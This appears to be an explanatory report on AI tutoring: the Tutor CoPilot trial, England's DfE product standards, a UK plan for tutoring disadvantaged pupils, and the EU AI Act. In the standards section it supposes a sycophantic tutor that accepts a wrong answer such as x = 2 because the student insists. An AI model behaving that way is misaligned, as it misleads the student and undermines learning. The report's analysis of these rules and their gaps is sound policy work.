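Tutor CoPilot leaves the human tutor in charge of the conversation. The tutor presses a button during an online chat, and the software removes names, sends the last 10 messages to an LLM and displays three possible replies. The tutor can use one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025, *Tutor CoPilot*) tested it between March and May 2024 in mathematics sessions for students in a southern US school district. They randomly gave 388 tutors access to the tool, while 395 worked without it. The 1,013 students were in grades 3 to 6, according to J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*.

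Students whose tutors had access passed 66% of their exit tickets (short checks at the end of a lesson), compared with 62% for other students. The weakest tutors benefited most.

| Tutors | Passed without the tool | Passed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |

Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their reasoning more often and gave less generic praise. Access to the tool raised the pass rate by 4 points, but Wang and colleagues estimate that using it in a session raised the rate by 14, so tutors apparently used it in fewer than a third of their sessions. Some tutors found its suggestions "too smart" for the grade and had to simplify them.

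An exit ticket comes straight after the lesson, so it is weak evidence of lasting learning. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would raise standardized test scores by 0.024 SD. That is a very small effect, but the tool costs only about $20 per tutor per year on top of the tutor's pay. FEV Tutor, which employed the tutors, adopted the tool for all its sessions but had gone out of business by January 2025.

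Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found that only 20 of more than 800 papers had strong causal evidence. They too conclude that AI support can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors. But a tutor who needs help with the mathematics is also less likely to notice a wrong suggestion.

Human tutors could also focus on the students who benefit most from their time. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites preliminary evidence that lower-performing students gain more from combined human and AI tutoring than higher-performing students do.

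### England's product standards

No authority discussed here requires a person to approve each message an AI tutor sends. The standards from England's Department for Education (DfE), *Generative AI* (2025), describe how a product should behave. The DfE published them in January 2025 and added sections on students' cognitive, emotional and social development on 19 January 2026. The standards are guidance for companies that sell to schools and colleges, although parts refer to existing laws on data protection and online safety.

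The 2026 version of *Generative AI* is most specific about when a product should give students answers. By default, a product should begin with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. Switching to a mode that gives answers more freely should be difficult or require a teacher's approval. The product should also report to teachers how often students ask it to do their thinking for them.

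The standards treat complete worked examples like full solutions, which seems too strict for beginners. The DfE names only one exception, for reviewing prior knowledge, and beginners have little to review.

To limit dependence, products should have time limits that teachers can override but students can't. Products should also record how long each student uses them and avoid names, characters or phrases that suggest a person. LearnLM had a human name in the 2025 trial, which would conflict with the rule on names, but the DfE introduced that rule after the trial had ended.

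The standards also prohibit sycophancy and unjustified confidence. Their example of sycophancy is flattery ("That's a brilliant idea"), so it is less clear how they apply to a tutor that accepts a wrong answer, such as x = 2, because the student insists. That tutor would at least mislead the student, which the standards also prohibit.

The standards cover accuracy in much less detail. Developers should test each new version before release, and the product should consistently perform as intended, but the standards set no maximum error rate and no method for measuring it. They list automated marking as a use of AI without specifying how closely the marks should agree with a teacher's.

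### The plan for disadvantaged pupils

The British government announced in January 2026 that it would make AI tutoring tools available to schools by the end of 2027. The tools could support 450,000 children on free school meals in Years 9 to 11 each year, according to *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*. In April, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* narrowed the plan to Years 9 and 10 but kept the same number. The government offered up to eight companies £300,000 each to develop tools for English, mathematics, science and languages. The tools must meet the Department for Education's standards, and the companies were to test them under teacher supervision.

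That supervision can't work as it did in the Eedi trial. If a reviewer can handle 3.5 chats at once, a class of 30 would need about nine reviewers when everyone was chatting. At the trial's estimate, one reviewed session a week for 450,000 pupils would also cost about £15 million over a 39-week school year, compared with about £65,000 for the computing alone. Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reports tutors' concerns that the tools will lack human oversight and put children's safety at risk.

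The government has since chosen eight companies. Their contracts pay for research and development, but supplying tools to schools will require a separate purchase, according to *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The notice describes the evidence for existing tools as limited.

National benchmarks could fill the gap on accuracy. The government wants them to check whether AI models are accurate, safe and suitable for a pupil's age, and teachers are helping to write the test conversations and scoring criteria. But according to the programme's web page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, the benchmarks are not yet meant to tell schools which tools are suitable. No one has shown that scores on other tutoring benchmarks predict learning, a weakness the national benchmarks will also need to avoid.

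The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) plans three randomized trials in England for spring and summer 2027, which may provide better evidence. One will test Gemini's Guided Learning with Year 9 mathematics homework over six weeks. Another will compare guided AI, standard AI and no AI for science revision. Pupils in that trial will take a test without help one to two weeks later.

### The EU AI Act

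The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results guide what a student learns next. This covers software that marks exams, and probably a tutor that picks the next exercise based on its own assessment of the student. It may not cover a general chatbot that only answers questions. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory work, which might include software that only transcribes handwriting for a human marker.

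Companies that make high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the Act specifically mentions the danger that overseers will rely too much on the system's output. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems until December 2027 at the latest.

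### What the rules leave open

England's standards and the EU Act cover different failures, and both leave important decisions to developers.

| Failure | England's standards | EU Act, for high-risk systems | Left to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mathematics or physics | Testing before release | Appropriate accuracy, stated in the instructions | The acceptable error rate |
| Giving away answers | Hints first, solution after an attempt | No specific rule | What counts as a genuine attempt |
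| Agreeing with a wrong answer | No sycophancy or misleading claims | No specific rule | How hard to press the tutor in tests |
| Dependence | Time limits, usage reports, no human persona | No specific rule | The length of the limits |
| Wrong marks | No specific rule | Accuracy, records and human oversight | How closely marks must match a teacher's |

These open decisions can determine whether a rule works. For example, if a product accepts "idk" or a random number as a genuine attempt, a student can get the full solution in two messages. A developer who tests accuracy only on typed algebra won't learn how often the tutor misreads a force diagram.

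The DfE expects suppliers to support their claims with robust and transparent evidence, so schools in England can ask for a tutor's error rate, the model version it applies to and the kinds of problem in the test. They should also ask whether anyone looked for errors in the messages that reviewers had approved.
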